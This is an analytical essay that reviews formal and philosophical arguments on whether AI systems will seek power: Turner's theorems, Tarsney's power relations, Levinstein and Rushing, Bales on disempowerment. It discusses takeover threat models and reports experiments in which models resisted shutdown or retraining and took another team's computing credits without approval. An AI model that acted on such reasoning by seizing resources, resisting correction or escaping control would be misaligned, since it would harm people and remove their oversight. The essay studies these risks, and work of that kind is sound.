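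They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the training-compatible set, which seems to me the least believable of their assumptions. It means that success in training carries no information about what the agent will value in new situations. Even the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal, doesn't fit this assumption. It learned to run to the end of the level, a simple goal closely related to the right one, whereas a random draw would have assigned arbitrary rewards to every position it had never seen.

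### Turner's later view

Turner no longer thinks we can learn much about the risk from AI from the original theorems. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters, and the resulting network need not have reward, or anything like it, as a goal. The note describes the work with Tadepalli as more realistic. That work doesn't require optimal agents, and relies on the fact that one can redirect many decision procedures by changing their goals.

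*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) goes further and criticizes counting arguments in general. It mainly disputes the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against us because most possible systems are schemers. Turner compares this with training a network to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all other sums wrong, but real networks learn to add. A footnote describes both of Turner's papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments.

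A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that people who make counting arguments about scheming mostly don't mean to count functions. Even if this is a good defence of those arguments, it doesn't apply to the theorems, which do count reward functions.

Turner doesn't conclude from this that AI systems are safe. The memo doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When asked about training a system on outcomes for a long time, until it pursues its ends in all sorts of circumstances, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because "you might well get agency, and that agency might be broadly scoped", though Turner didn't think it obviously led to doom. The argument from power-seeking assumes that people will build goal-directed planners. Turner has therefore withdrawn a piece of evidence for the power-seeking premise, but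 hasn't argued that the premise is false of such planners.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humans

Even if the theorems described real AI systems, they would show that many systems avoid shutdown, which is a much weaker claim than that many systems disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. In the argument from power-seeking, resistance to shutdown mostly answers the objection that we could switch off a system that was trying to take over. It doesn't show that a system would try to take over, and neither does seeking POWER, since an agent could want to be better at achieving its goals in order to save the whales.

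Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Their model has only one agent, so any humans in it are part of the rules that determine which state comes next.

The best reply is that the theorems cover much more than shutdown. They apply to any choice between two branches where one contains a copy of the other. People who can switch a system off today can also do it tomorrow, so the system may have fewer lasting options if they keep that ability than if they lose it. An optimal agent takes the better branch however small the advantage, so the concern remains even if the agent cares about its options only a little.

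I think this is a good reply, but whether the fork has that shape depends on facts that the theorems don't establish. Gallow argues that getting rid of humans might leave fewer choices open, and there may also be easier ways to stay switched on. Turner notes in his post that the fastest way to reach a random place on Earth usually starts with a drive to the nearest airport, unless you own a jet that can take off from anywhere. An AI system that can keep running by being useful, or by storing a copy of itself somewhere safe, may not need to disempower humans, just as the jet's owner doesn't need to go to the airport. The bridging premise has to be that, in the situations we actually put AI systems in, taking power from humans is a step towards most of what they might want.

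### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, since it seems easy to remove by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland. This is a large network of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave, and nothing that happens there affects anyone. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the optimality theorem, going there is optimal for most reward functions. If Dreamland has 96 states and all the rewards differ, entering it is optimal for a patient agent in at least 96% of permutations of those rewards.

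If agents would go to Dreamland, developers can solve the problem by telling them about it. If they wouldn't, presumably a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it implies that the number of states in a region doesn't show how attractive the region is. The theorems' argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

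I think a defender of the theorems should change what they count and accept that agents would stay out of Dreamland. Training is likely to produce goals about things like patients, coins or profits. Every state in Dreamland is the same in those respects, and so is shutdown, while the world outside can contain many patients or few. An agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible therefore has a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This explains why Dreamland wouldn't work as a fix, and it resembles the reply to Gallow that similar worlds should get similar scores.

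But the defender's conclusion now depends on an assumption about what AI systems will care about. An agent that cares only about never harming a patient can achieve that by shutting down. The theorems were interesting because they seemed to apply to goals of any kind, and the defender's conclusion applies only to some.

### Permuted values and actual agents

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and most permutations of those values are irrelevant to its behaviour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make Thorstad more dangerous either, although it greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime.

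The model doesn't include training, so it can't support the natural link between permutations and behaviour, which is that a system with good values is lucky because slightly different training would have shuffled them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) calls this problem designer neutrality. If we assume nothing about the people who build AI systems, we learn at most that they should use some judgement. Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent system would need only modest moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but a system could see this without caring about it.

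Krakovna and Kramar's work suggests the best reply. We don't need every permutation to be likely. It is enough that training sometimes leaves a system's values in new situations more or less arbitrary, since the theorems then give us a reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. Let q be the probability that this happens, and let n be the number of alternatives that can each take the place of shutdown in the swapping argument. On Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions, the probability that a system avoids shutdown for this reason is at least

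q × n/(n + 1).

If q is 0.1 and n is 9, this comes to 0.09. Increasing n to a million brings it only to just under 0.1. Thorstad is therefore right about blackmail and murder, because adding bad options increases n without changing q. The theorems give a large probability of power-seeking only if q is large, and we can find out how large it is only by studying how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

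## Power as a wider range of achievable outcomes

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Tarsney keeps the main idea, that a powerful agent can do many different things, but drops the assumption that agents collect rewards this way. For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and it may value those outcomes in any way. "Wider" could mean several things, and Tarsney wants a meaning that lets us predict an agent's choices when we know nothing about what it wants.

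Ignorance matters here because Tarsney thinks the argument for catastrophe depends on a tendency to seek power that agents have by default, whatever their particular goals. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, developers can't be very confident, before they deploy a new system, that they have trained the tendency out of it.

### Lotteries and random agents

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some nodes the agent chooses a branch, at others each branch has a fixed probability, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node, which can include choosing at random. Together, the tree and the strategy determine the probability of each outcome, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery.

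Suppose a town council will turn an empty plot into a library, a swimming pool or a car park. A resident without any influence faces a single lottery over these outcomes, say a 1/3 chance of each. Another resident can veto one of the proposals, after which the council tosses a coin between the other two. This resident can choose among the lotteries (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), or mix them by picking a veto at random. Every lottery over the three outcomes is a point in a triangle, with a corner for each outcome being certain, and the lotteries available to an agent form a region of that triangle. We compare two agents' power by comparing their regions.

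Like Sia in Gallow's model, Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, and doubts the popular argument that sufficiently optimised systems must all behave this way. A random agent is an expected utility maximiser whose values for the outcomes, each between 0 and 1, come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the values of different outcomes never makes an assignment of values more or less likely.
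- The distribution doesn't rule out any range of assignments in advance.
- The agent has no chance of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

The agent chooses at random between options it considers equally good, and is certain that its values won't change.

There are then three grades of instrumental convergence. Each describes how a random agent chooses between two situations when a ranking of the situations it might get into places one above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher situation as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it always chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each grade must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. An even split is enough for the weak grade, as it was for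 "most" in Turner's theorems.

### Four relations

In the simplest relation, inclusion, X gives more power than Y if X offers every lottery Y offers and at least one other. Suppose Y offers only the library, while X offers a choice between the library and the pool. An agent that prefers the pool chooses X. An agent that prefers the library can get it either way, so it tosses a coin. If no agent values the two equally, a random agent chooses X with probability 3/4, so the relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

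However, much of that majority comes from the coin tosses. If X had even a tiny drawback, all the agents that prefer the library would choose Y, and X's share would fall to a half or less. The problem shrinks as X offers more outcomes. If X offered ten outcomes and Y only one of them, 90% of agents would strictly prefer X.

Interiority is more demanding. Y's region must lie inside X's without touching its edge, so that whatever probabilities Y offers, the agent could use X to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. A veto is better in this sense than having no influence. Unless the resident values all three outcomes equally, they do better by vetoing their least favourite than by leaving each with a 1/3 chance. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent.

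Both relations compare the same outcomes. But if we don't know what an agent wants, it shouldn't matter which outcomes it can control. The power to choose between a library and a pool, for example, seems greater than the power to get only a car park. Tarsney therefore adds a permuted form of each relation, which lets us relabel the outcomes of Y before comparing.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Strongest grade |
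|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers everything Y does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling Y's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling Y's outcomes | Strict |

Permuted inclusion falls short of the strict grade because the extra lotteries may be no use to anyone who doesn't already favour X. In Tarsney's example, Y gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns Y's lottery into one of X's, so X ranks higher under permuted inclusion. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so the choice depends only on which of the first two an agent prefers. Agents that prefer the first choose Y, agents that prefer the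 second choose X, and the two preferences are equally likely.

Permuted interiority breaks this kind of tie. A random agent is equally likely to prefer Y or its relabelled copy. Some agents only slightly prefer Y to the copy. Because the copy lies in the interior of X, X also contains an option they like a little more than the copy, and some of them like that option more than Y. A random agent is therefore strictly more likely to choose X than Y. The choice of X still isn't certain, because an agent that cares greatly about an outcome that only Y makes likely will choose Y.

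Thorstad's objection to Turner's theorems also applies to the permuted relations. The objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little from what it would do with permuted values. Inclusion and interiority avoid this objection because an agent with any values does at least as well with the larger range. They also don't depend on the condition about swapping values, which is open to the objection critics raised against Gallow's model, that agents probably value similar worlds similarly.

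### Survival, information and resources

The results for inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, and Gallow had complained that a suitable definition makes the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies in part that the results have implications for what agents will give up, because if X beats Y by interiority, any agent with goals will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get X. Tarsney also argues that the two relations cover several of the means on Bostrom's list.

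A destroyed agent makes no more choices, so it faces a single lottery. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion, and usually more by interiority too. Tarsney admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". For AI systems the idealisation can matter a lot, because people may react differently to a switched-off system than to one running but idle. If developers would replace a switched-off system with a more capable one with the same goal, being switched off might lead to a lottery that the system couldn't get by staying on, in which case the two options would be unranked.

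Free information similarly widens an agent's options. Imagine that a resident has the deciding vote between two candidates for mayor. One will build the library and the other the pool, but the resident doesn't know which is which, so either vote gives an even chance of each. After reading the manifestos, the resident can guarantee either the library or the pool, and can still get the even chance by ignoring the manifestos. The information has added lotteries to the resident's options without removing any. This is closely related to Good's theorem, which states that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to better thinking, which helps an agent learn more from the evidence it already has.

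Money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts. If they do, they give it more power by interiority. Tarsney considers this the loosest of the three connections because hardly any resource helps with every goal.

All this depends on what counts as an outcome. If Tarsney's outcomes recorded the agent's acts, as Gallow's worlds do, two different acts could never lead to the same outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority would ever rank one above the other. This difference helps explain why Tarsney finds support for survival and information while Gallow finds no general bias towards either.

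Tarsney discusses a case of this kind, an agent that intrinsically dislikes seeking power. Such preferences would prevent anything from being absolutely convergent, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any given act. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than a fondness for it, so Tarsney suggests that agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. This seems right for agents with random preferences, but if developers deliberately train an aversion into a system, we have reason to think its preferences aren't random.

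### Why real choices are rarely ranked

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows that inclusion is a demanding way to rank states. In Markov decision processes, one state gives an agent every future that another does exactly when the agent can do at least as well from the first state under every possible utility function. A single goal better served by the second state is therefore enough to stop the first from ranking above it. In Oberman's example, a rich but housebound person and a poor but mobile one each have an advantage that the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other.

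Gallow points out that a longer menu of options takes more time to think through, and that having more options than other people may cause resentment and damage relationships. These drawbacks don't refute Tarsney's result, because Tarsney's framework counts them as part of the outcomes. A longer menu that brings resentment therefore doesn't include every outcome on a shorter menu without it. But the drawbacks make the result less likely to apply. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely if ever face options ranked by inclusion or interiority, and defends the results as useful idealisations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games.

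One could instead measure power with a number, which would rank every pair of options. Oberman observes that all measures that never fall when an agent gains options can differ only on the pairs that inclusion leaves unranked. Economists who study freedom of choice have faced the same problem. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) compares procedures by the menus they give each person, finds that inclusion often leaves the menus unranked, and then uses a measure based on counting the options.

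Counting outcomes works well for agents with random preferences, as long as each option guarantees a particular outcome. If one menu has three outcomes and another has two different ones, such an agent's favorite of the five is on the longer menu 60% of the time, assuming no ties. When chance is involved, counting the outcomes an agent can affect is not enough, because how much the agent can affect each one also matters.

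### The incompleteness proof

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can do the job. More exactly, no ranking of all decision trees is weakly convergent and also strictly convergent whenever it puts one tree above another. The proof needs only two options. With three outcomes, we can describe them using the council's plot:

- Veto: the resident removes one outcome, and the other two get a probability of 1/2 each.
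- Campaign: the resident raises one outcome to 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

Suppose a resident hates one outcome and is fully satisfied with either of the others, so the values are (0, 1, 1). Vetoing the hated outcome gives an expected utility of 1. Campaigning for one of the good outcomes gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so the veto is better. Now suppose the resident is satisfied with only one outcome, so the values are (1, 0, 0). Campaigning for it gives 3/5, while a veto can only raise its probability to 1/2, so the campaign is better.

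Suppose nearly everyone in a population has values close to the first pattern, with each outcome equally likely to be the hated one, and a small minority has, between them, every other kind of values. This population meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and nearly everyone in it chooses the veto. In a second population, built the same way from the second pattern, nearly everyone chooses the campaign. A complete ranking must place one of these options at least as high as the other, and whichever it places there, it is wrong about one of the populations.

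One measure Tarsney mentions is the highest probability the agent could give an event, such as "a library or a pool", averaged over all events. The veto ranks higher on this measure, at about 0.69 to the campaign's 0.65. But that ranking doesn't help predict what someone who cares only about the library will do.

The veto and the campaign give different kinds of power. The veto suits an agent that is easy to please and mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, while the campaign suits one that is hard to please and wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely. If an agent values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at x, the veto is worth (1 + x)/2 and the campaign 3/5 + x/5, so the veto is better when x is above 1/3. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and then rescaled in this way, the veto is better two times out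 of three.

We can therefore still make predictions, but we need to know something about where the agent's values come from. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. For AI systems, we need to know whether training tends to produce goals that many futures would satisfy or only very few.

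### Absolute power

Some options avoid the problem. A resident who could decide what to build would have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better, whatever its goals, and absolute power ranks above every other situation by inclusion. It is worth 1 to the resident who only wants the library, compared with 3/5 for the campaign. It is also worth 1 to the resident who hates only one outcome, but that resident can already get 1 with the veto.

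Real agents will rarely have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, an agent that can make any outcome it chooses 99% likely has an expected value of at least 0.99. That position is better than any alternative with an expected value below 0.99, whatever kind of partial power the alternative offers. The incompleteness proof therefore matters less for a system with a good chance of reaching such a position, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try.

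Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, like our own, in which even the most powerful individuals have nothing close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and often rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Most choices there are between different packages of advantages, like the veto and the campaign, and the relations are little help in comparing them.

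The prediction therefore depends heavily on the empirical claim that some AI system will get far enough ahead of everyone else for near-absolute power to be within reach. Tarsney doesn't argue for that claim. Even if it is true, a system's incentive to seek such power depends on how far its present prospects fall short of the best outcome it can imagine. A system that is content with nearly everything likely to happen anyway would gain almost nothing from ruling the world, and might not accept even a small risk to do so.

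### Pizza and rivalry

None of this mentions humans, and an agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone losing any. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once.

This is possible because the definition treats other people's dispositions as fixed features of the tree. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since each could beat the moves the other is actually going to make, but two perfect players can't. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because each can then get what they want only if the others are unable to prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power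 for oneself means taking it from others.

To see how the step to disempowerment might go, suppose an AI system is deciding what to build on the plot, but people have a 10% chance of stopping it, in which case they build a car park. The system can then get the library with a probability of at most 90%. If it could take away their ability to stop it, without giving anything up or changing anything else, it could get the library for certain. It would also keep every lottery it had before, so disempowering these people ranks higher by inclusion. The system would gain from this unless it likes the car park at least as much as anything else.

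But "no other effects" is a big assumption, because the people may also supply the system with electricity or be the customers it wants to serve. If even one possible goal does better with people in control, inclusion no longer ranks disempowering them above leaving them alone. A system that wants to benefit humanity could also value its wide range of options and use them to give people what they ask for, like the deferential friends. An argument from Tarsney's results to human disempowerment therefore needs the further premises that the system wants something people would resist, won't defer to them, and would gain more than it lost by taking away their control.

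One party's gain in power can reduce another's, even without hostility. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help a user. They trained it to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions affect where things end up. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the empowerment of a bystander in the same space in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on its objective and abilities. Making the assistant more capable didn't always make this worse. The assistant was increasing the user's power, not its own, but the experiment supports the view that power in a shared space is often, but not always, rivalrous.

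Proving anything about human disempowerment also requires a measure of human power in the model. Oberman provides one for a person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk. The person's power is what they can guarantee themselves, under each possible utility function, whatever the system tells them. Oberman proves that as the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice increases, the system's range of influence never shrinks and the person's guarantees never improve. The proof assumes that the system could recommend anything the person might have done anyway, and that what the person does when not following the advice doesn't depend on it. The system's gain comes with the person's loss here because how much the person relies on the advice determines both.

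## Control of resources versus readiness to meet one's own goal

Tarsney's definitions of power make no reference to the agent's goal, but Levinstein and Rushing think that the power AI systems are most likely to seek depends on their goals. They name three things that people call power. Resource control power is control over resources that humans value. Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens. Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their central claim is that an AI system with a distant goal will predictably seek goal robust power, which may or may not lead it to take control of things humans need.

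### Control of resources that matter to humans

Levinstein and Rushing define power in the resource control sense as the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that are valuable to humanity. These include oxygen, lithium and money, but also other people's decisions and movements, so resource control overlaps with power-over. The president of the United States is the most powerful person in the world in this sense, because the president can easily move money and goods and direct other people. The head of a major corporation also has a lot of this power, as do institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the Supreme Court.

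Resource control power covers only resources that matter to humanity. One of Jupiter's moons might be very useful to an AI system, but controlling it wouldn't decide our fate, whereas controlling all the iron on Earth might. This restriction makes the premise strong, because humans would survive only as long as an AI system with enough resource control power let them. The argument would then need hardly any bridging premise to reach human disempowerment. But it is hard to find a general reason to think that AI systems will seek that much resource control power.

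### Being ready for whatever happens

Two people are taking the bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still catch the flight. The money gives them power because it lets them change their plan. Someone has goal robust power if they are in a position to achieve their goals over the long run in varying circumstances.

Levinstein and Rushing think it is generally rational to seek robustness when a goal is distant. For example, a chess player in the opening can't work out how she will win, so she tries to control the centre of the board, which helps against most things her opponent might do. With few pieces left, she can go straight for checkmate. Similarly, someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home hardly needs to prepare for surprises. Levinstein and Rushing allow for exceptions even when a goal is distant, such as a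 fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

What makes an agent robust depends on its goal and on what it can already do. Money isn't especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you can drive. So we can't predict how an agent will prepare if we know only that it will seek robustness.

The claim that agents seek robustness is therefore very plausible, but partly because it is so weak. Being well placed to achieve one's goal is useful almost by definition, which was Gallow's complaint about a similar notion of power. The claim has some content, since it implies that an agent with a distant goal will prepare before it knows exactly what it will need, but the agent could do so by making friends rather than by stockpiling weapons.

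### What an observer can predict

If you meet a stranger, you can guess that they want food and social status and probably don't want the number of carbon atoms on Earth to be prime. The stranger has goal agnostic power if, given your guesses, they are likely to get whatever they want. Turner and colleagues define a related formal notion, POWER, and Bales borrows a related informal definition from Carlsmith.

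Levinstein and Rushing give no formulas, but a simple version shows how the two notions differ. Let P(e) be the probability that events take course e, and let P(g) be the observer's probability that the agent's goal is g. Let W(g, e) be the chance that an agent in a certain position achieves g if events take course e. Then

goal robust power for goal g = Σ_e P(e) × W(g, e)

goal agnostic power = Σ_g P(g) × [Σ_e P(e) × W(g, e)].

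The first formula averages over courses of events and keeps the goal fixed. The second averages over goals as well.

Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the stranger wants to write novels, a 30% chance that they want to cut carbon emissions and a 10% chance that they want to play professional baseball. Being president would give them a 10% chance of succeeding at writing novels, 90% at cutting emissions and 0% at baseball. Having $10 million would give them 80%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The presidency then scores 0.33 for goal agnostic power and the money scores 0.64. If you learn that the stranger wants to cut emissions, the presidency scores 0.9 and the money 0.5, although only your beliefs about the stranger have changed.

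An AI system with a fixed goal has no reason to care about what would help it achieve other goals, or about our guesses at what its goal is. Levinstein and Rushing therefore regard goal agnostic power as a tool for forecasting and for planning how to reduce the risk, not as something the system seeks. Systems will seek goal robust power, but forecasters can't say what that involves without knowing the systems' goals. They can estimate goal agnostic power without that knowledge, but the estimate is only as good as their guesses about what AI systems will want.

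Levinstein and Rushing are most confident in predicting that an agent will seek to survive, although the survival of a successor with the same goal would serve just as well. They are less confident that it will seek money. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up years of research to get rich. They are even less confident that an agent will seek the presidency, because holding it interferes with many goals, such as avoiding the media.

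Current AI systems don't consistently pursue even their own survival. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tested 15 models on decisions that affected the models themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining instead of doing what its user needed. This happened in 26.4% of episodes, and the rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers built pressures towards self-preservation into the scenarios, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. But Google developed both the model with the lowest rate and the model with the highest, which suggests that the tendency depends a lot on the details of training.

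### From readiness to resources

Levinstein and Rushing argue that we can't predict which plan a smart agent would choose to reach its goal without knowing a lot more about the agent. Suppose you want a Twitter account with a hundred thousand followers. You could get famous first, get rich and pay people to follow you, learn to write scathing tweets, or take over the world and force people to follow you.

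Whether a takeover would serve an AI system's goal depends on the system's starting position as well as its goal and abilities. A system might have internet access but no body or money. It might want humans around to trade with, since they can do physical work for it, and its dependence on electricity could make a takeover harder. Even if a takeover would achieve its goal, a simpler plan might too.

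Levinstein and Rushing also argue from how planning works. An agent that seeks robustness has to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge how each plan might fail. It has to work backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold first, and then break those conditions down further. The traveller, for example, notices that the bus and the taxi both depend on traffic while the train depends on track maintenance. Such an agent looks for the particular resources its plan requires, so Levinstein and Rushing expect AI systems to seek control of resources only if their goals specifically demand it.

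An experiment on current systems is consistent with this. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud-computing credits without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In the cloud-credits task with the procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

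These models took what wasn't theirs mostly when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, and even then they usually didn't take it. However, the tasks were short and the stakes small, and, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's goals. A system with a much more ambitious task might constantly run into obstacles.

Levinstein and Rushing suggest that the most robust plan for Bostrom's pi-calculating system might be to seed the galaxy with tough microbes engineered to calculate pi. Filling the universe with computing hardware would be faster, but the hardware would be more vulnerable to rival AI systems, aliens or cosmic accidents. Similarly, instead of seizing chip factories, the system might try to ensure that an economy can produce chips, improve their designs and survive environmental damage.

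These examples show that a system can be robust without seizing raw materials, but they aren't very reassuring. Microbes that can live anywhere can presumably live on Earth. A system that needs an economy to make its chips has a reason to protect ours only while it lacks a better one, and once robots can run the factories, the economy it protects might have no place for us.

### When takeover would be among the best means

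Levinstein and Rushing describe three ways an AI system's plans could be disastrous for us. The system might see humans, or another AI system we could build, as a real threat to its survival. It might need large amounts of a raw material that we also need. Or it might kill us as a side effect, the way humans kill animals when they develop land.

The threat to survival seems the hardest to limit to a few unusual goals. A robust plan has to allow for whatever is most likely to disrupt it, and for many AI systems that will be people, who can switch them off, retrain them or build a competitor. The chess player likewise holds the centre because she has an opponent. But a lot can go wrong in a takeover, so an agent that wants a robust plan also has a reason to avoid starting a fight it might lose. That reason weakens as AI systems become more capable relative to us.

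Some people think humans would normally die as a side effect of what AI systems do. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, offer a mathematical argument for part of this. They divide the universe into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the region where humans live. If it can extract resources there without using more than it gains, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts something from the human region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about that region,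 as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. It can destroy a digit to get one unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the human region has ten digits and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan destroys at least nine of the ten. But if there are only three 0s elsewhere, the agent needs to destroy only three digits and gains nothing from destroying the other seven. So an agent that is indifferent to humans is very dangerous if it can always use more resources, but much less so if it soon has enough.

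Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even if such an agent could get resources from space, it could take Earth's as well, and would leave them alone only if they weren't worth the effort of taking. That effort seems small for a very powerful system, and the gain could be large, as each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with humans for as long as it gained more from trade than from force, but they expect this to end once the agent is much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

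Their agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, so it never has to prepare for surprises. Under uncertainty, even an agent with a modest goal might want spare resources in case something goes wrong. But wanting some reserves doesn't imply wanting everything humans have, so Thorstad's question of how much power agents will pursue comes up again.

### What the 25% is an estimate of

Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about whether AI systems will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, at least until we know what their goals will be and how they could robustly achieve them. In a footnote, they give a personal estimate of 25% for the probability that an advanced AGI system (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better) will pursue power in this way. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation,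 and it is unclear from their wording whether they mean a typical system or at least one among many.

The 25% estimate covers attempts to gain power that would threaten us, whether or not they succeed. If half of them succeeded, for example, the probability of a successful attempt would be 12.5%. Levinstein and Rushing think systems that plan towards distant goals are almost certain to seek goal robust power, so nearly all of the doubt is about whether a system's preparations would threaten us. A general argument that preparation is rational can't settle that. We would have to know whether the system answers a question and stops, or has to keep a company growing indefinitely and has good reason to think we will get in its way.

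## Power over humans and power to bring about outcomes

Levinstein and Rushing ask whether AI systems will seek power in a way that threatens humanity. Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. Bales doesn't think this assumption is especially likely to be true, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it. But writers on AI takeover have mostly argued that AI systems could seize a lot of power, and have said much less about why humans would then have none.

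### Two concepts of power

The distinction between power-to and power-over comes from political philosophy. Bales's definition of power-over, as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, follows one that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957. In 1972 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". On Pitkin's account, power is whatever makes somebody able to do something, which need not involve other people.

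Peter Morriss, another theorist of power-to, treats power as a disposition, which someone can have without ever using it. An AI system that could control a government but never does would still be powerful in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a dispute about how power-over and power-to are related. Some philosophers regard power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose your will on others. Pitkin and others think the two are fundamentally different. On either view, the argument from power-seeking has a gap, because an agent that wants abilities in general needn't want control over people. This is true even if such control is one of those abilities, just as someone who wants to speak many languages may have no interest in Latin.

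Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998), in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position. This gives the coach a lot of power over the players, but they consent to it, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and further their careers. An AI system that directed air traffic could similarly have power over pilots without disempowering them.

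### Three ways for humans to lose power

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

- **Domination:** someone or something has illegitimate power over humans.
- **Incapacitation:** humans lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

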